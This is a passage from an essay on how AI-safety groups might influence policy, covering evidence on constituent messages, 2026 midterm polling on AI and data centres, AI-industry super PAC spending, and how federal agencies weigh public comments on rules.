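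The same essay includes a model that tries to adjust for this. It scales the state results by population and then halves the effect, because Congress gets more attention. By this estimate, 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. Changing one outcome would cost about $58 million, including the value of volunteers' time, compared with $3.1 million in California. The essay presents these figures as rough guesses. A deeper problem is that the calculation assigns a value to each message, when the Michigan results suggest that the first twenty had nearly all the effect.

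The best evidence on a contested national issue comes from Britain. In July 2019, the People's Vote campaign wanted a second referendum on leaving the European Union. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, analyses an experiment on 119,362 of the campaign's supporters whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. Four-fifths received an email asking them to write to their MP. Of those, 3.4% did so through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1% of those who got no email. The emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, an average of fewer than ten each.

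Supporters will therefore write in on a bitterly contested issue if asked. The researchers didn't measure whether any MP changed position, and Britain left the EU six months later without a second referendum. ControlAI also saw modest results, crediting more than 10,000 subscriber emails with at most ten signatures.

The wording of an appeal can greatly affect how many people act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020) describes experiments in which an environmental group emailed 101,451 people. Warnings that climate change threatened their health or food made readers more concerned, but the two warnings cut the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15%. Warnings about AI catastrophe might have the same drawback. In another experiment, 3.7% of a health-care group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11% after an email that quoted their own earlier survey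 answers. A small group that knows its supporters could do this cheaply.

### What voters said about AI in 2026

Public concern about AI grew during 2026, alongside a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, and describe this as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to act.

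Voters can call any number of issues important, so AI may have mattered to most of them without being the deciding issue for many. In another exit poll, about nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor in their vote. When the same poll asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Republican voters put immigration second.

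CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who identified as Republicans didn't want a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates, even though President Trump strongly supported building more. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump.

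Other observers see a larger role for AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by a team of survey researchers, reports on an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the poll can't show whether the opposition or the support came first. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some of their supporters may have picked up the view from them.

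The winners' own stories are even weaker evidence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who criticised data centres and won, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. Legislators' beliefs about why seats were won or lost may matter more than the true cause. One Republican technology lobbyist told the same reporters that closeness to the AI industry was part of the reason Republicans lost seats. If Republicans believe this, they have the kind of fear that Arnold describes. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted in a news agency story carried by NDTV Profit, expects members to fear voters on this issue much more than they fear the industry's election spending.

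### Data centres, jobs, children and catastrophe

Most of this pressure isn't about the risks safety groups were founded to reduce. In the August survey, 65% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry in general, and presumably fewer were thinking of a catastrophe. Voters then approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, including a ban in Ohio.

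A legislator can respond to each of these worries without regulating the most capable models:

| Voters' concern | A measure that would address it | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Local bans, limits on water use, protection from higher electricity bills | Small if developers build elsewhere; larger if bans are widespread enough to restrict computing power |
| Jobs | Retraining, notice of layoffs | Almost none |
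| Children | Age limits and safety rules for chatbots | Small, unless the rules also require testing or incident reports for the underlying models |
| Catastrophe | Mandatory testing, incident reporting, limits on development | Direct |

Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat for the Democrats in South Carolina, campaigned on a technology agenda that included phone-free schools and more protection for children online. She could keep both promises without voting on any rule for advanced AI. On Mayhew's account, most members of Congress will prefer measures like these, because they are easy to explain and voters can see them working.

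The issues do overlap. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose data centres, so a campaign on one issue may find supporters for the other. Some politicians have connected the two. For example, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia talked about the risk of extinction in his victory speech. A popular bill, such as one on children's chatbots, can also carry a less popular provision, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

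A safety group that joins a data-centre campaign should decide in advance which provision it wants. Suppose joining raises the chance that an AI law passes from 20% to 40%, but lowers the chance that such a law includes mandatory testing from 50% to 20%. The chance of getting mandatory testing then falls from 10% to 8%, even though a law is twice as likely to pass.

### Many districts or a few

Whether a group should spread constituent pressure widely depends partly on how much an office needs before it reacts. Suppose a group can generate 1,430 calls about a little-known bill in a state legislature. It could arrange 65 calls to each of 22 legislators, or 22 calls to each of 65. If the Michigan result holds, and calls make each legislator who gets them 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the first plan gains 2.6 votes on average and the second gains 7.8. In that case, the group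 should spread its calls as widely as it can, at least among legislators whose votes are in doubt.

In Congress, the same plan would probably go unnoticed among thousands of other messages. Suppose an office takes notice only when an issue makes up a tenth of its messages over two weeks, or about 600 out of 6,000. If 3.4% of supporters write when asked, as in the People's Vote experiment, a group needs nearly 18,000 supporters to reach that level in one district, almost 90,000 in five, and 7.7 million in all 435. The one-tenth threshold is only a guess, but even if it were ten times lower, a small group could hardly cover the whole House.

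Pressure in a few districts or states is enough when the group knows which lawmakers' votes it still needs and those lawmakers have reason to fear their voters. To win the four Republican votes that an AI bill needs in the Senate, its supporters could concentrate on perhaps six or eight states with persuadable senators. In each state, they need enough voters who care deeply to threaten the senator's margin, which doesn't require a majority. An organised group of residents fighting a data centre might be large enough, though it would first have to take an interest in the bill.

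Committee chairs are harder to pressure this way because many hold safe seats. A chair who won by 70% to 30% could lose almost a fifth of the vote and still win, so a few thousand angry constituents are no threat in a general election. They might be a threat in a primary, where turnout is much lower. Without that threat, working directly with the chair's staff is probably a better use of the group's time.

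Wide pressure is necessary when many votes are missing or when party leaders must be convinced that the whole country cares. Overriding a veto by Trump would take about 40 Republican votes across the two chambers, and no small group could run an intense local campaign for each of those members. The members would need to face voters who were already alarmed, perhaps after a serious accident, and who knew how their own representative had voted. A safety group with a dozen staff can't create that much concern, but it can have a bill ready beforehand, if possible with a recorded vote on it.

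## Does election money buy more in a few races or in many?

Donors who want different AI laws can also try to change who sits in Congress, as two networks of super PACs did in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, spent in about fifty races. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed 17 candidates for Congress and put more than half of its recorded spending into one primary.

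Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its arms, Think Big, spends on Democratic races, and another, American Mission, spends on Republican ones. Public First began a few months later to counter it. Public First is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026), so the contest was partly between two parts of the AI industry.

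### Who spent what, and who won

At the first count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, and two of its races were undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 had won. NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more, and Public First says it spent over $63 million. A week later, Greene (2026) reported in *Democrat Scott Colom Wins Nail-Biter Mississippi Senate Race* that the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith had lost one of the two undecided races. Leading the Future's final total is therefore 41 or 42 wins, depending on the other.

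Federal election filings show much less money. They cover independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate without the campaign's involvement. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker page based on the filings, reports $37.3 million across 50 races. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) reports $18.5 million for one of Public First's two main arms, and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) reports $7.9 million for the other.

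| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 or 42 | 10 |
| Share of recorded spending on the largest race | 22% | 57% |
| Effective number of targets | about 12 | about 3 |

The filings leave out state elections, issue advertising and gifts to other committees. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in California. But more than $30 million of Public First's claimed spending remains unexplained, so the last two rows cover only the part of each campaign that outsiders can check.

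On that part, the networks differ by a factor of four in how widely they spread their money. Leading the Future spent in fifty races, but more than a third of its recorded spending went to two of them. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a Democrat running for the House in New York, and $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina.

### Why the win rates mislead

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. In May, Leading the Future announced support for Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, two front-runners for Senate nominations in safe Republican states. Its strategist Zac Moffatt said the aim was to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders" (Fox News, 2026). Its rival, Public First, also backed Hern. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker of the filings,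 recorded $808,000 for him from Public First and $221,000 from Leading the Future. A victory for Hern would improve both networks' records, although they want opposite laws.

Suppose a network has $20 million. It could give $500,000 to each of 40 favourites and raise their chances of winning from 95% to 96%. On average 38.4 of them would win, but only 0.4 would win because of the money. It could instead spend $2 million on each of ten candidates in close races and raise their chances from 50% to 58%. On average 5.8 of them would win, 0.8 because of the money. The second plan has twice the effect on who sits in Congress, even though its win rate is 58% instead of 96%.

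The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Leading the Future thought money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

Research gives this some support. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on whom people voted for in general elections. It did find effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. But most of the experiments tested doorstep visits, calls and mail, whereas the AI networks bought a lot of television and digital advertising.

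A candidate who wins a primary can also lose the general election. Public First spent about $700,000 to help Alexandra Mealer in a Republican runoff in Texas, which she won in May by 69% to 31%. In November she lost by 15 points to Leticia Gutierrez, a Democrat who had raised $215,000 by mid-October and bought no advertisements. Trump had carried the district by 20 points two years earlier. The Connector's *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (2026) describes several similar results, including one in North Carolina, where a candidate who had spent only $55,000 by mid-October beat an incumbent.

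The national swing to Democrats outweighed most differences in strategy. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that 44% of all outside money in decided general-election races backed the winner. The figure was 3% for the main Republican super PAC in Senate races and 100% for a leading Democratic one. Half of Leading the Future's recorded money supported Republicans, and several of them lost competitive races, as did several of Public First's. The same spending might have looked well judged if the country had swung toward Republicans.

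### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its plan from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the crypto industry built for the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist. Such a network publicly raises a very large fund, then spends heavily against a few politicians who want strict rules and gives smaller amounts to many friendly or possibly friendly candidates in both parties. The attacks are meant to frighten other legislators, while the gifts earn goodwill and raise the share of the network's chosen candidates who win.

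The plan seemed to work in 2024, when Fairshake claimed that 91% of its candidates had won. It also took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and a critic of crypto, though Trump carried Ohio easily that year. In 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, but Trump supported that law too.

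Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. A Fairshake spokesman pointed to victories in 86 of the 93 races it had entered. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the network won all 74 races where its candidate was the likely winner, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million backed losing candidates. White is a long-standing critic of the crypto industry, but her breakdown is more informative than the overall win rate.

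The crypto industry as a whole spent money on 100 seats, 26 of which got almost identical sums of about $150,000, according to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Brown's race alone took about 38% of the money, so the effective number of targets was seven at most. The weakness of concentrating money this way is that everyone watches the result of the biggest attack. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from fear, and that members now have less reason to be afraid. But neither Brown's defeat nor his return two years later, in a Democratic wave, shows much about the power of crypto money.

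### The attack on Alex Bores

Alex Bores was Leading the Future's equivalent of Brown. He was a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, and he ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. The network named him as its first target, and according to the filings, he was the only congressional candidate it spent significant money to defeat.

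The two networks then drew each other into spending more. At the end of March, Think Big had spent $2.4 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $500,000 for him. By June 17 the figures were $7.8 million against and $6.9 million for. Public First passed its rival in the final week, and the filings ultimately showed $15.0 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026).

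Bores lost on June 23. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another state legislator, had 39.1%. Spending on Lasher's side totaled about $18 million, compared with $15 million on Bores's. Lasher's total combines the $8 million with $10 million from a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg (HR NEWS, 2026). Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman.

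No one can say whether the attack decided the race. It did if it moved slightly more than 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher. But some observers thought it helped Bores, because he could campaign as the man the AI industry feared. Bores says the spending raised the profile of AI as an issue. He may be right, though as the losing candidate he has reasons to think so. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

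Leading the Future's difficulties came afterwards. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's role, and he backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million, three times what the attack on Bores had cost. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June to oppose industry-backed candidates, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and both lost.

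Late in the campaign, Leading the Future's network had $34 million in cash, but by October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races. Sledge interprets this as a retreat from an angry public. The network may also have been saving money for 2028, when it says it will spend again, or spending less because it believes primaries matter more.

### Deterrence and backlash

The attack on Bores could have been worthwhile for the network even if it cost $33 million in spending and lost donations, provided it made enough other legislators drop strict AI bills. Sacha Haworth, who runs an advocacy group critical of the technology companies, says the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* repeats her remarks from WIRED.

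The network can give many members a reason to hold back, even if it can afford only a few attacks, by saying in advance that it will attack whoever leads. Suppose 100 members would consider sponsoring a strict bill, the network can afford four attacks of $8 million each, and an attack lowers a member's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. The first sponsor then expects to lose the full ten points, compared with an average of 0.4 points per sponsor if the network chose its targets at random from all 100. The other 99 therefore have a reason to wait for someone else to go first.

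Safety groups can weaken the threat by spreading it across many members. If 40 members introduce the bill together and no one is clearly in charge, the members lose an average of one point each from four attacks. This is a reason to recruit many original sponsors, even when two or three of them will do nearly all the work.

The deterrent effect in 2026 is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. Even so, two well-known advocates of regulation won House seats with help from Public First. Wiener wrote California's law on advanced AI, and Manny Rutinel wrote Colorado's broad AI law. Members of Congress have seen that a legislator can write a strict state law and still win, but may face an $8 million campaign in a primary.

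For Leading the Future, the backlash probably outweighed the deterrence this time. It is known to have lost donations, whereas any deterrence is a guess, and many voters were already hostile to AI by November. Crypto had an easier time in 2024 because few people had strong feelings about it. An industry that voters dislike takes a greater risk when it attacks a critic openly, since voters learn from the attack that the critic opposes the industry. Some of the AI networks' advertisements avoided this risk by not mentioning AI, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found in Texas. But candidates who won with such advertisements have no reason to think voters chose them for their views on AI.

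### What the winners did next

Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed soon disagreed with it on AI policy. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. As governor, he will be able to sign such regulations into law.

Ben McAdams of Utah, who got $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails" after the election and said AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids". This is a less clear break with Leading the Future, which says it wants a federal framework too. The test will be whether he votes to override state laws. Jimmy Panetta of California, who got about $600,000, kept closer to his backer's position, stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

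The winning candidates Public First supported have so far spoken in favor of its goals. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, for example, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency standards. But she already co-chaired the House Democrats' AI commission, so the money may have helped keep an ally in office without changing her views.

Statements in the week after an election are weak evidence of how members will vote. The evidence on how donations affect access is better. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members who had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would be told that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their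 offices were told.

The experiment measured who attended the meetings, so it can't show whether a donor's argument persuaded anyone. It also tested ordinary donors rather than super PACs, which can't legally give to candidates. A member may feel less grateful for advertisements she had no part in than for a contribution, or more grateful if the advertisements won her the seat.

Studies of votes find weaker and less consistent effects. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. In many of these studies, it is hard to tell whether contributions changed votes, because groups give to members who already agree with them.

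Stratmann (2002), in *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?*, reduced this problem by comparing House votes in 1991 and 1998 on whether to repeal limits on banks' business. An extra $10,000 from banking interests was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the chance that a member voted for repeal. Banks may still have given more to members who were already moving toward supporting repeal.

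Few voters followed bank regulation in the 1990s because it was technical, so members could please donors with little political risk. The same was true of AI a few years ago, but voters now follow it much more closely. Contributions should therefore have less influence on recorded votes, though not necessarily on committee amendments that no newspaper reports.

### Few races or many

Spreading money over many safe seats makes the most sense for a group that wants access to future members and mainly hopes to block legislation. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed the Senate's 60-vote requirement. If the network's money makes a few dozen members willing to take its calls, it may be able to weaken a strict bill, though probably not to win a federal law that overrides state laws.

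Safety groups have less need to buy access, because many offices became willing to meet them in 2026 without a donation. They need more legislators who understand AI and will spend months on a bill. On Hall and Deardorff's account, one such member is worth more than several who are only grateful for a donation. This favours backing a few candidates with a record on AI in open-seat primaries, where money can still change the result.

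Public First followed much of this logic but spent most of its recorded money on one race. The day before the primary, filings showed $10.8 million spent for Bores, and later reports raised the total to $15.0 million. Most voters who were going to hear about him probably had by the time the final $4.2 million was spent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records that Public First spent $600,000 in Colorado against the incumbent whom Rutinel defeated. Rutinel might have won without that money in such a strong year for Democrats, but the final $4.2 million for Bores would have paid for seven campaigns of that size.

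## Do government agencies respond to outside groups, and to which ones?

Election money can change who sits in Congress, but agency officials, who write most of the rules that companies have to follow, don't run for office. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) cite an estimate that more than 90% of US law comes from agencies. On AI, officials at the Commerce Department decide which chips American companies may sell to China, and officials in Brussels supervise the developers of the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. Political scientists use the term bureaucratic responsiveness for how much agencies act on what politicians, organised groups or the public want, and they disagree about which of the three matters most.

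### How an agency writes a rule

Most US federal rules go through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final version. By the time the agency publishes a proposal, its staff have usually settled much of the text, often after informal talks with companies and other groups. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, also reviews important rules before the agency publishes them.

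Agencies have to answer significant comments on their proposed rules. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* recounts that the Supreme Court described this as a procedural duty about a decade ago. A group that dislikes the final rule can therefore sue on the ground that the agency never answered its objection. According to *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), organisations tend to submit very long comments that seem designed for such lawsuits, while individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information.

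Agencies issue some rules without taking public comment. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term and found that 182 had no comment period. Her employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigns against the administration's deregulation. The law does allow exceptions, including one that matters a great deal for AI. Export controls are largely exempt from notice and comment, so the public has no right to comment before the Commerce Department changes the rules on chips.

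### Whom do agencies listen to?

On one account, agencies respond mainly to the legislators who fund and oversee them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways for Congress to supervise an agency: "police patrols", in which committees look for problems themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they step in when affected groups complain. Legislators generally prefer fire alarms, because the groups find most of the problems and the legislators get credit for fixing something that someone cares about.

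McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) added that Congress can steer an agency through the procedures it writes into law. Comment periods, deadlines and rights to sue give legislators and their allies warning before an agency commits itself. These procedures can also favour some groups over others. On this account, an advocate should approach the few legislators who oversee the agency. If the Commerce Department missed a deadline for a chip-security rule, a safety group would complain to the chair who controls the department's next hearing. The group would also try to get favourable procedures into any new law, such as a duty to consult independent researchers about AI incidents.

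Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts more weight on reputation. Agencies need scientists, journalists, politicians and the people they protect to see them as competent. Approving a dangerous drug damages the FDA's reputation, and so does delaying a good one while patients die. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had received more press coverage and when a wealthy organisation represented its patients.

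An advocate who accepts this account would take evidence to the agency's technical staff and to the outsiders whose respect the staff want. A government team that tests AI models would be embarrassed if independent researchers found a serious danger it had missed. Companies can put similar pressure on the agency by complaining that slow testing is keeping a useful product from the public.

Theories of capture hold that the regulated industry has the most influence over an agency. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Part of the reason is that each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and benefit 300 million people by $5 each. The total benefit is three times the total cost, but $5 is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist,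 while each company could sensibly spend millions opposing the rule.

Industry can also gain control by submitting so much technical material that other participants can't keep up, which Wagner (2010) calls "information capture". She blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter the material. Information capture is a particular danger with AI because developers know far more about their unreleased models than any agency does.

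If an industry has captured an agency, a safety group will achieve little by asking the agency's officials for help. The group should instead look for companies that would gain from the rule it wants, such as auditors or developers that already test their models thoroughly, or ask legislators to give the agency its own experts and the power to demand data. The group should also be slow to conclude that an agency has been captured. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats Carpenter's warning that a rule matching industry's wishes doesn't prove capture, since officials may have reached the same view on the merits.

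| Account | What moves officials | Whom an advocate should approach |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | Complaints that reach the committees in charge of their powers and budget | A few legislators on those committees |
| Reputation | Fear of a visible failure; the respect of experts | The agency's technical staff, plus scientists and journalists they take seriously |
| Capture | Industry's information, pressure and offers of future work | Companies that would benefit from the rule; legislators who can strengthen the agency |

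All three accounts support fairly concentrated advocacy, though on the reputation account a group may also need a wider audience. Officials also have their own aims. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Rachel Potter describes how agencies design and time their rules to avoid pressure from lobbyists and the other branches of government.

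### Business comments and silent opponents

Researchers have usually measured influence by comparing a proposed rule with the final one and checking whether the changes match what commenters wanted. Early studies of this kind found little sign that business did better than anyone else. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as its share of the comments rose. According to the Center for American Progress, more than 57% of the comments in that sample came from business interests and 6% from public interest groups.

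McKay and Yackee (2007) found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction favoured by whichever side dominated the comments. This suggests that a side that doesn't comment risks having the rule changed against it. Rossi and Stack (2023) note that many rulemakings attract no comments from individual citizens or groups representing the public. If nine companies oppose a reporting rule and nobody else writes, three supportive comments from safety groups would raise the share in favour from zero to 25%, but three more comments among five thousand would hardly be noticed.

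These studies can't fully separate influence from agreement. Businesses may comment most when they know an agency is already wavering, and counting changes after the proposal misses anything lobbyists won or blocked earlier, which could be a lot. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated companies sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

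The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* raises the possibility that business lobbying can intimidate an agency. If officials leave a strict requirement out of a proposed rule because they expect businesses to oppose it, researchers who compare the proposed and final rules will find no change and may conclude that business had no influence.

Lobbying can also change a rule during White House review by OIRA. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) compared the texts that agencies sent to OIRA with the texts that came out. According to *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation, they measured the differences with plagiarism-detection software and found that lobbyists, especially from business, succeeded in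 getting changes. The finding is useful for small groups because one office reviews important rules from many agencies, and its staff will meet outsiders who ask.

### Form letters and detailed comments

An advocacy group can also encourage thousands of supporters to send the same short comment. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues compared 1,049 such campaigns with a random sample of 417 comments from companies and organisations. The campaigns addressed 22 EPA rules proposed from 2012 onwards and finished before Obama left office.

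EPA staff mentioned 81% of the campaigns at least once in their published responses, about the same as the 79% for organisations' comments. But they mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. The gap was still 11 to three after Balla and colleagues accounted for length, sponsor and type of rule. The most frequently mentioned comment they describe, from a New Hampshire electricity company, came up 154 times.

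They also checked whether five features of each rule moved in the direction a comment had asked for: how many companies the rule applied to, how many activities or substances it covered, how strict its limits were, its deadlines, and its monitoring requirements. A comment that asked for changes to four of these features scored 0.5 if the EPA made two of the changes. Organisations' comments scored 0.42 on average and mass campaigns 0.26. More than half of all comments scored zero.

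The gap may have more to do with who was commenting than with whether they used a mass campaign. Companies and others facing regulation wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, whereas groups that wanted strict rules ran 68% of the mass campaigns. In the fullest statistical model, the difference between campaigns and other comments was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, but groups seeking strict rules still got less of what they asked for. This is surprising for Obama's EPA, which generally sympathised with environmentalists. Perhaps the agency had already proposed the strictest rule it thought it could defend, so any later change was likely to weaken it.

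Lengthening a form letter helped only slightly. The expected number of mentions was two for a campaign letter of the median length, 190 words, and four for one of 1,273 words.

Mass comments sometimes appear to succeed. In 2015, the EPA administrator told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported her agency's proposed rule on protecting waterways, and the final rule was in line with that support. Campaigns had produced about nine in ten of those comments, but they supported something the EPA already wanted. The Federal Communications Commission's change of position after 2014 is a better example. It had proposed letting internet providers sell faster access to companies willing to pay, and dropped the idea after receiving a large number of hostile comments. President Obama had also put pressure on the commission by publicly urging it to adopt stronger rules.

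If public pressure campaigns work, it may be by attracting politicians' attention. *Policy Influence*, by Devin Judge-Lord, found little evidence that these campaigns change agencies' decisions, but coalitions of commenters were more successful when they included more members of Congress. This fits the political-control account, though legislators may also join coalitions that are likely to win anyway. A safety group with one free week would probably gain more by asking three members of the relevant congressional committee to sign a letter to the agency than by collecting another 10,000 form comments.

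### Answering a comment without acting on it

Since agencies have to respond to comments, they may discuss a group's argument at length and then reject it. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, tested this on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, using text analysis to track changes in the binding provisions separately from the preamble, where agencies explain their decisions. About two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response.

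Agencies often cited comments that they ended up rejecting, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this to build a record that will survive in court while remaining free to decide as they wish. A safety group cited many times in a final rule would therefore need to check what the rule requires before claiming success. Even the third of citations that accompanied changes don't measure influence, because an agency may have made some of those changes for other reasons.

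*When Will They Listen*, Stuart Shapiro's study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but a much smaller share of requests for a different policy. Comments about a rule's legal basis got detailed answers but rarely changed the policy. For AI, a request to define "critical safety incident" more precisely may be easier to win than a request to lower the threshold for reporting one. A precise definition may matter nearly as much as a lower threshold, since a vague one can let a company decide that nothing it experiences counts.

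Business has a somewhat better record in financial regulation. *Comments that Count* (2026) examined letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission about corporate governance rules. Letters from publicly listed companies were more likely to be cited in final rules and to lead to material changes, especially when they favoured management. The companies that wrote also tended to have weaker governance, so the commission heard disproportionately from those with the most to lose. This is compatible with Love's results, because a group can be cited often and lose most of the time, yet still do better than any other group.

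### Who supplied evidence on AI?

Tran and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about AI. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model" and found 208 results. They kept the 40 proceedings, across ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Some were proposed rules and others were only requests for information. Together they had attracted 13,698 comments.

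The researchers then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed 582 items that were near-copies of other comments, supporting attachments, or files without readable text. The remaining 2,664 comments, about 19% of the total, are a good sample of long submissions but don't reliably reflect public opinion.

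The researchers used AI models to extract the sources that each comment cited and help classify them. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter cited in a comment of average length:

| Commenter | Sources cited | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 |
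| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Civil society organisations cited more sources of every kind, including laws and government documents. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while their trade associations relied more on legal and government sources. About 42% of the research citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not clearly differ between types of commenter.

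Businesses were the largest group of commenters in the final sample. But on this evidence, AI companies are not overwhelming regulators with research in their public comments, although the theory of information capture might predict that they would. More than half of the citations that commenters made to their own work came from just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses.

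Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before an agency, and businesses as advocates for a particular policy. This goes further than their data allow, because they did not record which policies a comment supported, and an advocate can easily choose twenty papers that all favour the same policy.

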